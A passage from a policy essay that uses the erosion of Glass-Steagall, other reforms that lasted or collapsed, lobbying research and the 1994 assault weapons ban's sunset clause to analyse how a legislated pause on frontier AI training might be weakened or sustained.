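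Courts blocked several early attempts to get around the act. In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped banks from selling something very like a mutual fund, partly because their regulator had not explained how the act allowed it. In response, regulators began to publish long legal justifications. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chevron* that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

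In April 1987 the Fed's board voted three to two to let affiliates of Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust underwrite commercial paper and some other restricted securities. It reasoned that government bonds did not count as "securities" under section 20, because banks could already trade those themselves. It read "principally" as "substantially" rather than "chiefly", a looser reading that might have allowed up to half of an affiliate's business. It then decided that an activity was not substantial if it brought in less than 5 to 10 percent of an affiliate's revenue, and set the limit at 5 percent.

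Because the limit was a share of revenue, an affiliate could do more restricted business by expanding its other business. An affiliate that earned $190 million from government bonds could earn $10 million from restricted securities under a 5 percent limit, about $21 million under a 10 percent limit, and about $63 million under a 25 percent limit.

The securities firms' trade group sued. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, acknowledged that the Fed's orders would partly "dismantle the wall of separation", but found the phrase "engaged principally" ambiguous and the Fed's reading reasonable. It rejected the banks' looser reading, under which a bank could have joined with Merrill Lynch, one of the country's largest investment houses. At the banks' request, the court also struck down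 the Fed's cap on each affiliate's share of the market for each kind of security, because nothing in section 20 supported the cap.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) describes the later steps. In 1989 the Fed raised the limit to 10 percent and let five banking companies' affiliates underwrite corporate bonds and stocks as well. In 1993 it let affiliates adjust their revenue figures for changes in interest rates, and in 1996 it stopped counting the interest on most highly rated bonds toward the limit. The most active affiliates were still close to 10 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*. In December 1996 the Fed raised the limit to 25 percent. The banks had originally asked for 10 to 15 percent, and in less than ten years they had received more.

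Travelers, a large insurance and securities company, still could not own a bank, but in 1998 the Fed let it buy Citicorp under an exemption that gave a new owner of a bank two to five years to sell off any forbidden businesses. Wilmarth quotes a banking lawyer who objected that the exemption was not for "warehousing them in hopes that the law would change". Congress changed the law in November 1999, repealing sections 20 and 32 and leaving sections 16 and 21 in place.

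### Drift, layering and conversion

Political scientists have studied how a rule's effect can change this much while its text stays the same. Jacob Hacker developed the idea of drift in his work on American social programs. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) applies the term to cases in which people deliberately keep a rule unchanged while changing circumstances alter its effect. The US minimum wage, for example, loses value as prices rise, so its opponents need only prevent an increase. In conversion, people redirect a rule to a purpose its drafters did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded the courts to use it against labor unions.

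Kathleen Thelen and her co-authors also describe layering, in which lawmakers add new rules beside an old one and the additions gradually change how the rules work together. James Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that gradual change often happens where doubts about how to interpret and enforce a rule let people apply it in new ways.

| Date | Step | Kind of change |
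|---|---|---|
| 1956 | A new law lets companies that own banks also own firms "closely related" to banking, and the Fed later lengthens the list | Layering |
| 1970s | Money market funds come to work much like bank deposits while the 1933 text stays the same | Drift |
| 1987–1989 | The Fed reads "engaged principally" to allow 5 percent, then 10 percent | Conversion |
| 1993–1996 | The Fed changes which revenue counts and raises the limit to 25 percent | Conversion, which the Fed justified by drift |
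| 1998 | Travelers buys Citicorp under an exemption for winding businesses down | Conversion |
| 1999 | Congress ends sections 20 and 32 | Open repeal |

The Fed's rulings are a clearer example of redefinition than of conversion, because the Fed always claimed to be enforcing the Act's original purpose. By 1996 it had authorized 41 of these affiliates, which were commonly called "section 20 subsidiaries" after the section that Glass had hoped would abolish them.

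The Fed's reasoning in 1996 also shows that drift can make a rule stricter. Fees on stocks and risky bonds were higher than fees on commercial paper, while commissions on ordinary brokerage had fallen. An affiliate could therefore get closer to the limit without doing additional restricted business. The Fed treated this as a distortion and corrected it. Regulators had been less concerned about drift in the other direction. When a New York savings bank complained in 1979 that money market funds were taking deposits in violation of section 21, the Justice Department decided their shares were not deposits.

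### Why rulings did more than repeal bills

Repeal bills failed for years because the financial industry was divided. Large banks wanted to enter the securities business, securities firms and insurers wanted to keep them out, and each side could find enough allies in Congress to stop the other. Suárez and Kolodny (2011), in *Paving the Road to "Too Big to Fail"*, argue that unity or division within business strongly affects financial policy.

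The Fed's 1987 decision needed only three votes, but reversing it meant getting a bill through the same divided Congress. The status quo advantage (the edge held by whoever defends the rule in force) therefore shifted from the ban's defenders to the banks. Congress stepped in once, with a moratorium on new securities powers in August 1987, but it expired the following March and the Fed's interpretation remained.

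The failed bills helped the Fed, which said in 1996 that it had put off reviewing the limit in the hope that Congress would act. If a legislature debates a pause for years without changing it, an agency could use the same excuse.

Repeal still mattered after the rulings. Wilmarth points out that a later board or court could have reversed them. The final campaign for repeal cost $300 million in lobbying and political contributions, and he points out that the banks would hardly have spent so much on a formality. Banking companies' share of US corporate bond underwriting rose from 25 percent in 1998 to 75 percent in 2003, partly because repeal let them buy whole securities firms.

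But the rulings probably made repeal easier. In 1996 the Securities Industry Association warned that a 25 percent limit would leave banks with little reason to support a broader bill. Yet the banks kept pushing for one, and in 1997 and 1998 the securities firms and insurers joined them. Once banks could do a good deal of securities business, the law mainly kept securities firms out of banking, so those firms had little reason left to defend it.

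Few others were in a position to object. The Fed received 42 comments on the 25 percent proposal, 26 of them from banks and their trade groups and one from a community group. By comparison, regulators received about 8,000 letters on the Volcker Rule. Until then the act's best defenders had been securities firms, which were protecting their own profits and could afford to sue. After they changed sides, the main groups still defending it were community banks and insurance agents. Wealthy companies might also defend a pause, such as those that would otherwise lose to the leading developers, but their support might not last. Congress could make a pause less dependent on them by giving citizens or safety groups an explicit right to sue over waivers and definitions.

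In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. That makes an exact repeat of 1988 less likely. But Congress can still let an agency define a term, and a pause law would almost certainly do so, because legislators cannot foresee how AI will develop.

### Market change or lobbying

The law professor Paul Mahoney (not Thelen's co-author) argues that market pressure made Glass-Steagall ineffective. As Wilmarth summarizes his argument, inflation and new financial products destroyed the act's economic basis in the 1970s, and it was a dead letter by 1999. Wilmarth agrees that the pressure was real but denies that it made the act's failure inevitable. Congress could have lifted the cap on deposit interest while keeping commercial and investment banking separate. Money market funds needed the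 Securities and Exchange Commission's permission to offer checks, and the Fed could have refused to let banks process the checks.

Wilmarth's argument is more convincing. Market change explains why the banks wanted to escape the ban and why their requests sounded reasonable, but it does not explain why the Fed raised its limit from 5 percent to 25 percent. Officials chose to raise it at the banks' request.

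That does not prove capture, because the Fed also had reasons of its own. It cited research finding that bonds underwritten by bank affiliates before 1933 had performed at least as well as other bonds, which weakened the case for the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, Canada does not restrict its banks as Glass-Steagall did, yet its financial system was steadier than the American one in the mortgage crisis of 2007 and 2008, although comparisons between countries are inconclusive overall. Brookings (2016) criticizes the "morality tale" that blames the repeal for the 2008 crisis, whereas Wilmarth thinks the crisis might not have happened if the act had remained intact. Some of the erosion may therefore have been good policy. If the original justification for an AI pause came to look weak, the pause would also face honest doubts as well as lobbying.

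### Phrases in a pause law

"Frontier model" has the same weakness as "engaged principally", because both depend on a comparison. If it means one of the most capable models in the world, a company could argue that its new system does not qualify because a rival's is better. Each release, at home or abroad, would then raise the threshold for the pause. Legislators could avoid this by writing the law to compare new systems with those on sale the day it passed.

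A computing threshold, usually a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, could be weakened even though it is a number, as the Fed's limit was. An agency might raise it, or keep it and stop counting failed runs or the computing used to produce training data. Even an unchanged threshold would allow a stronger model every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Someone would have to keep lowering it, and companies could weaken the limit just by blocking those changes. A limit set as a share of a company's computing would be worse still, since the company could raise the amount allowed by expanding everything else.

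An exemption for "research use" would be popular, and universities would have a good claim to one. But a company could train a forbidden model as research, keep it, and then ask for permission to sell it, much as Citicorp and Travelers merged first and got the law they needed afterward. Small exemptions also produce evidence that can be used to justify larger ones. In 1996 the Fed justified the higher limit by citing nine years of experience with affiliates it had itself allowed. A cap on the size of research runs would help, as would a requirement to delete the model when the project ended.

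Companies could dispute even a word as plain as "training". They could claim that it covers only the long first run that produces a general model, and not fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. Developers now get much of their improvement in programming and mathematics from this later training. Removing qualifiers from the law would not prevent such disputes. Section 21 forbade securities firms to take deposits "to any extent whatever", but officials allowed money market funds because they decided that the funds' accounts were not deposits. A pause law could count all the computing used to build a model and every earlier model it was based on. Even so, a company could improve a model without any training, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

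## Reforms that lasted and reforms that collapsed

Glass-Steagall lost its strongest defenders when the securities firms stopped profiting from it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked more broadly why some reforms that serve the general public without strong interest groups behind them last after Congress passes them, while others erode. He followed six American reforms for years after enactment, and most of them weakened. Steve Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* explains that this often happened without repeal, through what Patashnik called "smothering," in which a reform remains law while later policies destroy its spirit. Kelman had helped lead one of the six, an overhaul of government purchasing in the 1990s.

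Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the institutions and alliances behind the old policy. For example, an agency closes, companies that depended on the old rules fail or change their business, and other companies make investments that only pay off if the new rules stay. Where none of this happens, the groups that lost keep their organizations and their allies in Congress, and can wait for public attention to fade.

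Policy feedback theory builds on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 claim that "new policies create a new politics". In 1993 Paul Pierson described two ways this happens. Policies give groups money and access to officials, which changes what those groups can do, and they change how people understand their own interests. Social Security did both, and it helped turn retired Americans into the country's most politically active age group. An AI pause would not pay people a monthly benefit. Its benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen, so any feedback in its favor would probably have to come from organizations that the pause strengthened.

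### The airlines

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. It admitted no new major airline in forty years. Congress ended this system in 1978 over the industry's bitter opposition, and the same law included a sunset clause that closed the board at the end of 1984. Sunset clauses usually make restrictions easier to end, but this one made the reform harder to reverse, because the old airlines would have needed the board to get their protection back.

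New airlines appeared, several old ones went bankrupt, and the survivors invested in hub airports that suited the new rules. Average fares fell, but the cheapest operators did not always win. According to The American Prospect (1992), World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for as much as 20 percent less than American or United, yet it disappeared while those two moved toward dominance, because they had national networks and could cut prices selectively against newcomers. So two of the biggest airlines from the regulated era had learned to do well without regulation.

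Most of the industry did not do well, which makes its failure to win back protection a puzzle for Stigler's theory. Michael Levine (2006), in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?*, points out that 25 years of competition had hurt airlines, unions and suppliers while greatly benefiting travelers, who were not organized. He argues that regulation had made the airlines alike and given them the same political interests. Competition then produced many different kinds of airline, and a rule that helped one would harm another, so they never united behind a bill.

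Levine's explanation is awkward for advocates of a pause. A single limit on all frontier developers would give them the same grievance, much as the old board gave the airlines the same interests. A pause would also forbid the most obvious new investment, whereas deregulation lifted a restriction and new investment followed without further effort from the government.

### The tax code refills

In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress cut tax rates and paid for the cuts by closing loopholes. The top rate on personal income fell from 50 to 28 percent. According to Mehrotra and Bayer (2019), in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*, the yearly cost of special tax breaks in 2004 dollars fell from $500 billion in 1986, or 8.7 percent of the economy, to $360 billion in 1988, or 6 percent. By 2002 it had climbed to $685 billion, or 7.5 percent. Measured against the economy, more than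 half of the reduction had been reversed within 14 years.

The economist Milton Friedman had predicted this before the bill passed, writing that lobbyists and members of Congress in need of campaign funds would bring back old loopholes and invent new ones. After the reform, the same few committees still wrote tax bills under the same rules, and Patashnik complains that the law did nothing to make new exemptions harder to grant. *Simple, Fair, and Pro-Growth* (2005), the report of the President's Advisory Panel on Federal Tax Reform, counted nearly 15,000 changes to the tax code since 1986, more than two a day. That count includes changes of every kind, so it shows how easily Congress could act but little about who gained.

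Lobbying does not fully explain what happened. Congress raised the top rate to 31 percent in 1990 and 39.6 percent in 1993, which hurt rich taxpayers. Mehrotra and Bayer put much of the blame on growing budget deficits. They also note that the public never had a high opinion of the law. Less than a third of Americans had expected it to make the tax system simpler or fairer.

Some legal scholars who extended Olson's work have a more cynical theory. They argue that legislators gain from keeping valuable tax breaks uncertain, because the companies that want them keep donating, and that closing loopholes in 1986 reminded everyone that Congress could reopen them. If that is right, an AI pause that Congress had to renew every year would give its members a reason to keep the companies anxious, as would a power to exempt individual companies.

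### Medicare's 16-month law

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which passed by a wide margin, protected old people from very large medical bills and added coverage for prescription drugs. President Ronald Reagan had agreed to it on condition that the elderly pay for it themselves, so Congress raised all enrollees' premiums to cover a third of the cost and added a charge on better-off retirees of up to $800 a year for the richest.

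Many of those retirees already had similar coverage, and they had to start paying before most of the benefits arrived. Opponents falsely claimed that every retiree would owe $800, and support collapsed even among poorer retirees, who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the law by large margins 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*.

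A large group with modest individual stakes brought down this law, which Olson's theory would not predict. But retirees already had organizations, they voted in large numbers, and each of them could see the charge. A pause could provoke similar opposition if it shut down AI products that people were already using at work. A pause that only blocked more capable systems would probably provoke less, because people usually fight much harder to keep what they have than to get something new.

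### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later agreements turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and in poorer ones in 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the world now makes almost none of these chemicals outside permitted uses.

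DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for years. It scaled back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. That year it endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs had low margins and brought in about 2 percent of its sales. The substitutes sold for several times as much, and few companies could make them. Once DuPont had built factories to make them, a weaker treaty would have let cheap CFCs undercut its new products.

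Trade rules barred members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed out and, after a few years, from selling to them, so a country that refused to sign risked losing its supply. From 1990, rich countries financed a fund that covered poorer countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. The fund paid for particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, so its spending directly reduced demand for them.

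The treaty worked less smoothly where substitutes were poor. Rich countries were due to phase out methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests, by 2005. American strawberry growers and others said they had nothing as good and received exemptions for more than ten years.

The CFC ban, which Patashnik did not study, suggests a change to his answer. The companies that made CFCs kept their power, but they came to support the ban because they could sell substitutes to the same customers. AI companies have no equivalent product yet. The nearest would be a powerful system that developers could show to be safe, and nobody knows how to show that. Losing CFCs also hurt DuPont far less than a pause would hurt a company like Anthropic, which sells almost nothing except AI. Google is closer to DuPont's position because its large advertising business could support it during a pause.

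Enforcement was also easier. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, although such a run needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

### Where feedback fails

Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer warned in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that scholars had mostly studied cases in which feedback worked. They wrote that it can fail when a law gives each beneficiary too little to care about, delivers its benefits too late, or leaves its opponents' institutions in place. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that the more votes a law had against it, the more likely a later Congress was to amend it. A law passed in a crisis is also vulnerable because its opponents can say that the crisis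 is over.

Like Olson, they expected the people who gain from a general-interest reform to stay unorganized. When such a reform does build support, it usually does so by changing institutions or giving companies that provide a service under it "spoils" to protect.

Their own test cases were the Dodd-Frank Act and the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law. They thought Wall Street might end up with a diluted version of Dodd-Frank, and the 2018 law did dilute it somewhat. They were too pessimistic about health care. The law had passed without any Republican votes, its main benefits did not begin for nearly four years, and they believed it would probably be secure only if Democrats won in 2016. Republicans won, tried to repeal it in 2017 and failed. By then millions of people had insurance through the law, and hospitals, which had already pressed Republican governors to accept its money,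 stood to lose a great deal from repeal.

One part of the same law did fail. It created an independent board to hold down Medicare spending, whose recommendations would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative. Critics called it a rationing board, the industry lobbied against it, and Congress abolished it in 2018 before it had any members. Coffee's proposed watchdog for financial rules, or a similar one for AI, would need to start work quickly and win supporters.

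Later research has given more attention to policies that create their own opponents. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that analysts usually ask only whether a proposal can pass, and should also ask whether it will strengthen or undermine its own support afterward. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) finds backlash in nearly every area of American policy. He argues that policies provoke it by imposing losses, by overreaching, or by disturbing arrangements people are strongly attached to. An AI pause would deliberately impose very large losses. Depending on what it covered, it might also disturb arrangements that ordinary people are attached to.

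### What a pause would leave in place

By Patashnik's test, an AI pause looks weak. The companies would keep their researchers, data centers and customers. Chips that train models can also run them, so a company could earn money from its chips during the pause and return them to training soon after it ended. Ending the pause would require a change in the law or a waiver, but almost nobody would have to dismantle anything. Restoring airline regulation, by contrast, would have meant creating a new agency and taking routes away from airlines already flying them.

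A pause might become less vulnerable with time. Chips become outdated within a few years, researchers who cannot train large models may move to other work, and investors may put their money elsewhere. A study of federal spending programs that Patashnik and Zelizer cite found a 1 percent risk of termination in each of a program's first ten years, with the risk declining slowly afterward. At that rate, about nine in ten programs last ten years. But spending programs have grateful recipients from the start and a pause would not, so its risk in the early years would surely be higher than 1 percent a year.

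### Companies that might defend it

Some companies could profit from a pause, but in the first section's worked example, defending it would be profitable only for a company that gained more than $1 billion a year from the pause.

Auditors probably wouldn't have enough at stake to defend a pause on their own. Suppose the firms checking compliance earned $300 million a year in profit between them, and lowering the odds of repeal by one percentage point cost $10 million. That reduction would be worth only $3 million to the whole group. Auditors could still be useful allies, because they would have technical staff and a reason to attend every meeting with the regulator. But a total halt would leave them little to audit. They would do best under a rule that let training continue with a certificate, so they might lobby to replace the pause with inspections. If the AI companies chose and paid them,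 as companies usually do with their accountants, they would also have a reason to be lenient.

Companies that sell safety tools have a similar problem. A pause that ended only when developers met a safety standard would create demand for testing software, systems that watch for dangerous behavior, and devices that report what a chip is doing. A government research budget would add to that demand. But the suppliers' customers would mostly be AI companies, and a small supplier rarely campaigns against its biggest customer.

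Companies that sell existing models have more at stake. A new model normally loses much of its value within months because a better one appears. During a pause, the best model on the market would stay the best, and its owner would save the enormous cost of training a successor. But the pause would forbid that owner's next product, and its investors have paid for rapid growth. Its lead would also shrink, because competitors below the limit could keep improving until they reached it, and customers would then choose on price. A leading company might therefore support a pause in the first year and oppose it by the third.

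Rivals who are behind would gain from that process, because a limit set at the leaders' current level would let them catch up while the leaders stood still. They would support the limit until they reached it themselves, and then they would want what the leaders want. Until then, they could keep the industry from agreeing on what to ask for, which the airlines' history suggests would help a pause. Software companies that build products on other firms' models might join them, since a pause would make it harder for the leading developers to replace those products with a more capable model.

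Another of Patashnik's lasting reforms shows how a law can deliberately give companies a stake in keeping it. A 1990 law capped power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and gave the plants' owners permits that they could sell. Companies that had cleaned up early held spare permits, which would have become worthless if Congress had dropped the cap. An AI law could similarly cap the total computing power used for training and issue permits for it. Companies that held many permits would want the cap to stay tight. But this would limit training rather than halt it, and if today's leading companies received the permits for free, they would gain the protection from competitors that Stigler expected industries to seek. The government could auction the permits instead, but a company that had just paid billions for them would press hard to be allowed to use them fully.

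### Paying the companies that lose

Another approach is to compensate the losers, as Germany did for the owners of its closed reactors. In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, Elaine Kamarck explains that such side payments can win votes for a reform and help the affected groups accept it afterward. But they can also ruin a reform, and she says a climate bill failed in the Senate in 2008 partly because so many deals and exceptions had buried the original proposal.

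The form of the payment matters more than its size. In the worked example, each of the five firms lost $20 billion a year and got back $20 for every dollar it spent lobbying for repeal. If the government gives each firm $50 billion on the day the pause begins, that return does not change, because the firm keeps the money whether or not the pause survives. The firm can also spend some of the money on lobbying for repeal.

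An annual payment that stops when the pause stops would work better, because repeal would then cost the company money. But the payment would have to cover nearly all of what the company loses from the pause. Paying each company $5 billion a year would cut the return on a dollar of lobbying from $20 to $15, and lobbying would remain profitable until the payment passed $19 billion. For all five firms, that is more than $95 billion a year. The public in the example gains $200 billion a year from the pause, so it could afford the payments, but Congress could cut them in any annual budget, and the companies would then oppose the pause again.

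Smaller payments might do more good if they went to people who could otherwise take jobs elsewhere in AI, or to projects that the pause allowed. The ozone fund worked this way when it paid factories to convert. A government could pay a company for safety research on existing models if the company kept its largest chip clusters open to inspectors. The researchers' jobs would then depend on the pause, although their employer would still own the chips.

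## The assault weapons ban and the advantage of the status quo

Once a pause became law, its defenders would have the advantage of the status quo, which requires no spending. The banks gained that advantage in the Glass-Steagall fight when the Federal Reserve reinterpreted the law, and a sunset clause also gives it to a rule's opponents. The American ban on assault weapons shows how much difference this advantage can make.

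### How often lobbying changes policy

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied ordinary lobbying fights. Most accounts start with famous ones, which are rarely typical. The researchers sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a staff lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

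Policy did not change on nearly seven issues in ten in the first two years, and it still had not changed on six in ten after four years. Where it did change, major revisions were more than twice as common as minor ones.

Money predicted outcomes about as well as a coin toss. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time. According to a description of the book from Chicago Reference, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors was whether a group was defending existing policy.

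Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. When one side looks likely to win, its opponents usually mobilize too, and the two efforts tend to cancel out. Coalitions also mix rich and poor members, who win or lose together. Telephone companies paid for all of a campaign against a 3 percent excise tax and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organizations as its public face, but they failed to end the tax during the study. AI companies could recruit patients' groups in the same way.

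The results support only half of the prediction in the first section. Lobbyists do persist, since 62 of the 98 issues attracted lobbying for at least six years, but most of that effort did not change policy. American farmers, for example, wanted to sell food to Cuba, and their allies reintroduced a bill to open the trade in every Congress from 2001. The bill never came close to passing, because Cuban-Americans in Florida opposed it and presidential candidates needed Florida's votes.

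But four years is a short time. A Progressive Policy Institute review points out that change became more common between the second year and the fourth, and that a longer study might have found change on most issues. If every four-year period had the same 40 percent chance of change, only about one policy in five would go 12 years without one. The real share is probably higher, because the easiest changes come first. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the 98 issues to see whether the sides that won originally are still winning.

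### What the sample leaves out

The sample includes only issues that lobbyists were already working on. A Cato Institute review notes that, by the study's own account, money buys a place in the policy debate and the problems of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. Existing policy also reflects the lobbying of earlier decades, so a group can keep benefiting from past victories. Without an AI pause, the companies are the ones defending the status quo. By the study's findings, a pause would have poor odds of becoming law but good odds of surviving once enacted.

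It also provides little evidence about how a pause might weaken after that. The authors interviewed staff in government relations offices, who mostly deal with Congress, and warn that the sample may undercount disputes inside agencies, like those over the Dodd-Frank rules and the Fed's limit on securities revenue.

Business lobbying does much better when nobody opposes it. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the same 98 issues and found that business was less likely than citizen groups to succeed when it faced opposition. In the relatively rare cases without opposition, it was much more likely to succeed than other unopposed groups. A safety group with enough staff to contest every technical change might therefore matter more than one that could match the companies' budgets.

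Other researchers have found more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared opinion polls on many policy questions with the positions of the most powerful interest groups and industries. They concluded that business groups and rich Americans had substantial influence and average citizens had almost none. But they also found that the status quo had a strong advantage. Even when about 80 percent of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time.

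### Reform attempts in 189 countries

Olson later argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable societies accumulate interest groups that can block change, and so grow rigid as they grow rich. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) tested this with 3,590 attempts to change business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. The attempts covered starting a business, paying taxes, labor rules, insolvency, contracts and the rights of minority shareholders. The data include failed attempts, which most research on reform misses. About 71 percent of all attempts succeeded.

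In their model, a reform has to get past a number of veto points, such as a legislature or a high court. The more people who lose from the reform without compensation, the more likely each veto point is to reject it. If each of N veto points rejects the reform with probability r, the reform succeeds with probability (1 − r)^N. With r at 20 percent, the reform has an 80 percent chance of getting past one veto point, a 51 percent chance of getting past three, and a 33 percent chance of getting past five. The reformer can improve those odds by compensating the losers.

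The data fit the claim about veto points. "Technological" reforms, such as online tax filing, usually need no new law, and about six succeeded for every one that failed. For reforms that needed legislation or a ministerial order, the ratio was about two to one. The data do not fit Olson's claim about rich countries, where 84 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 51 percent in poor countries. The economists suggest that rich countries may be better at compensating losers, but they cannot separate that from other things that make reform easier.

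The paper reveals less about interest groups than its references to Olson suggest. It records which branch of government stopped a reform, but not who pressed it to. When President Mauricio Macri's labor bill failed in Argentina after street protests, the economists coded the failure as a veto by the legislature. The model also implies nearly the opposite of what Olson argued in 1965. In the model, only the number of uncompensated losers affects a veto, so ten million people who lose a dollar each are a bigger obstacle than five companies that lose billions.

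These governments changed policy far more often than the lobbyists in the American study did, partly because the economists included only proposals that a government body had officially announced and counted repeated attempts at the same reform as one, which succeeded if any of them did. But the gap also fits the American study's finding that the only resource reliably associated with success was having allies in government, mainly committee chairs and senior agency officials. The status quo advantage would probably protect a pause well against companies acting alone, but much less once a president wanted to loosen it, particularly if the president could do that without Congress.

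### The ban of 1994

President Bill Clinton signed the assault weapons ban on September 13, 1994, as part of a large crime bill. It outlawed the manufacture and sale of 19 named models of semiautomatic guns, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger, and of other guns that combined two or more military features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. It also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. People could keep the guns and magazines they already owned. The House had approved the ban that May by 216 votes to 214, and its supporters had accepted a clause ending it after ten years.

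Republicans won both houses of Congress two months after the signing, and Clinton later gave the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, much of the credit. In March 1996 the House voted by a wide margin to repeal the ban. The Senate never took up the bill, and the ban stayed in force.

Supporters of the assault weapons ban had to pass a new law in 2004 to keep it. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but he did little to get one. About two-thirds of Americans wanted the ban extended, according to that year's National Annenberg Election Survey. On March 2 the Senate added a ten-year renewal to a bill the NRA badly wanted, which would protect gun makers and dealers from lawsuits. The NRA then asked its allies to defeat the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8, with the bill's own sponsor voting no. House leaders never scheduled a vote on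 renewal, and the ban expired on September 13. A year later Congress passed the lawsuit protections without renewing the ban.

| | Repeal attempt, 1996 | Renewal attempt, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress did nothing | The ban stayed | The ban ended |
| House | 239–173 for repeal | No vote |
| Senate | No vote | 52–47 for renewal, in a bill that then failed |
| President | Threatened to veto repeal | Said he would sign a renewal |
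| Outcome | The ban stayed | The ban ended |

The ban survived in 1996 although the House voted against it by 66 votes. It expired in 2004, when most senators, the president and most of the public were on record in its favor, because under the sunset clause opponents only had to keep one chamber from voting on renewal. Without that clause, they would have needed 60 senators to overcome a filibuster and repeal the ban, and 52 had just voted to renew it. The ban would almost certainly have outlasted that year, and perhaps the next two decades, unless a court struck it down.

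Supporters of the ban have never won it back. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a new ban got 40 votes in the Senate. The House passed one by 217 to 213 in 2022, and the Senate did not vote on it.

Lobbying and procedure do not fully explain why the ban expired. The polls somewhat overstated its support, since only about half of the people Gallup surveyed that October favored outlawing these guns when the question did not mention an existing law. Opponents were also more likely to base their vote on the issue. The ban had not achieved much either. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mounts and sold nearly identical rifles, and millions of older magazines were still legal. A 2004 study for the Justice Department, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, estimated that renewing the ban would have a small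 effect on gun violence at best. A senator could have let it expire for honest reasons. An AI pause might have even fewer demonstrable results after ten years.

Gun making is a small industry, and the NRA's strength came from its several million members, many of whom voted mainly on gun policy. AI companies have far more money but no such membership. However, in 2004 the ban's opponents only had to prevent a vote in the House, which a rich industry could also try to do.

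Some restrictions outlast their sunset clauses. In 1988 Congress banned guns that metal detectors cannot find, also for ten years, and it has renewed that ban four times. Hardly anyone made such guns, so no industry wanted the law to lapse. In 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. That restriction lasts only a year at a time, but Congress kept renewing it in spending bills it had to pass anyway. When a House subcommittee left it out in 2019, the full committee restored it within weeks. An AI pause that expired every year might survive in the same way if Congress included it in the annual defense bill, but AI companies would have much more to gain from removing it than anyone had from editing embryos.

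### Who would have to act on AI

Proposals to slow AI differ in what happens if nobody acts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If they refused, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. No leading company stopped, and no government intervened.

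In October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it.

Amodei published his proposal in November 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had built a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

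The table assumes that a government had turned each proposal into law.

| Proposal | If nobody acts | To keep the limit | To end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Training resumes after six months | Legislators must pass an extension | Nobody has to do anything |
| Superintelligence ban, 2025 | The ban continues | Nobody has to do anything | Legislators, or whoever they appoint to judge the conditions, must lift it |
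| Amodei's wait, 2026 | The company may use the model after 60 to 90 days | The agency must extend the wait for that model | Nobody has to do anything |

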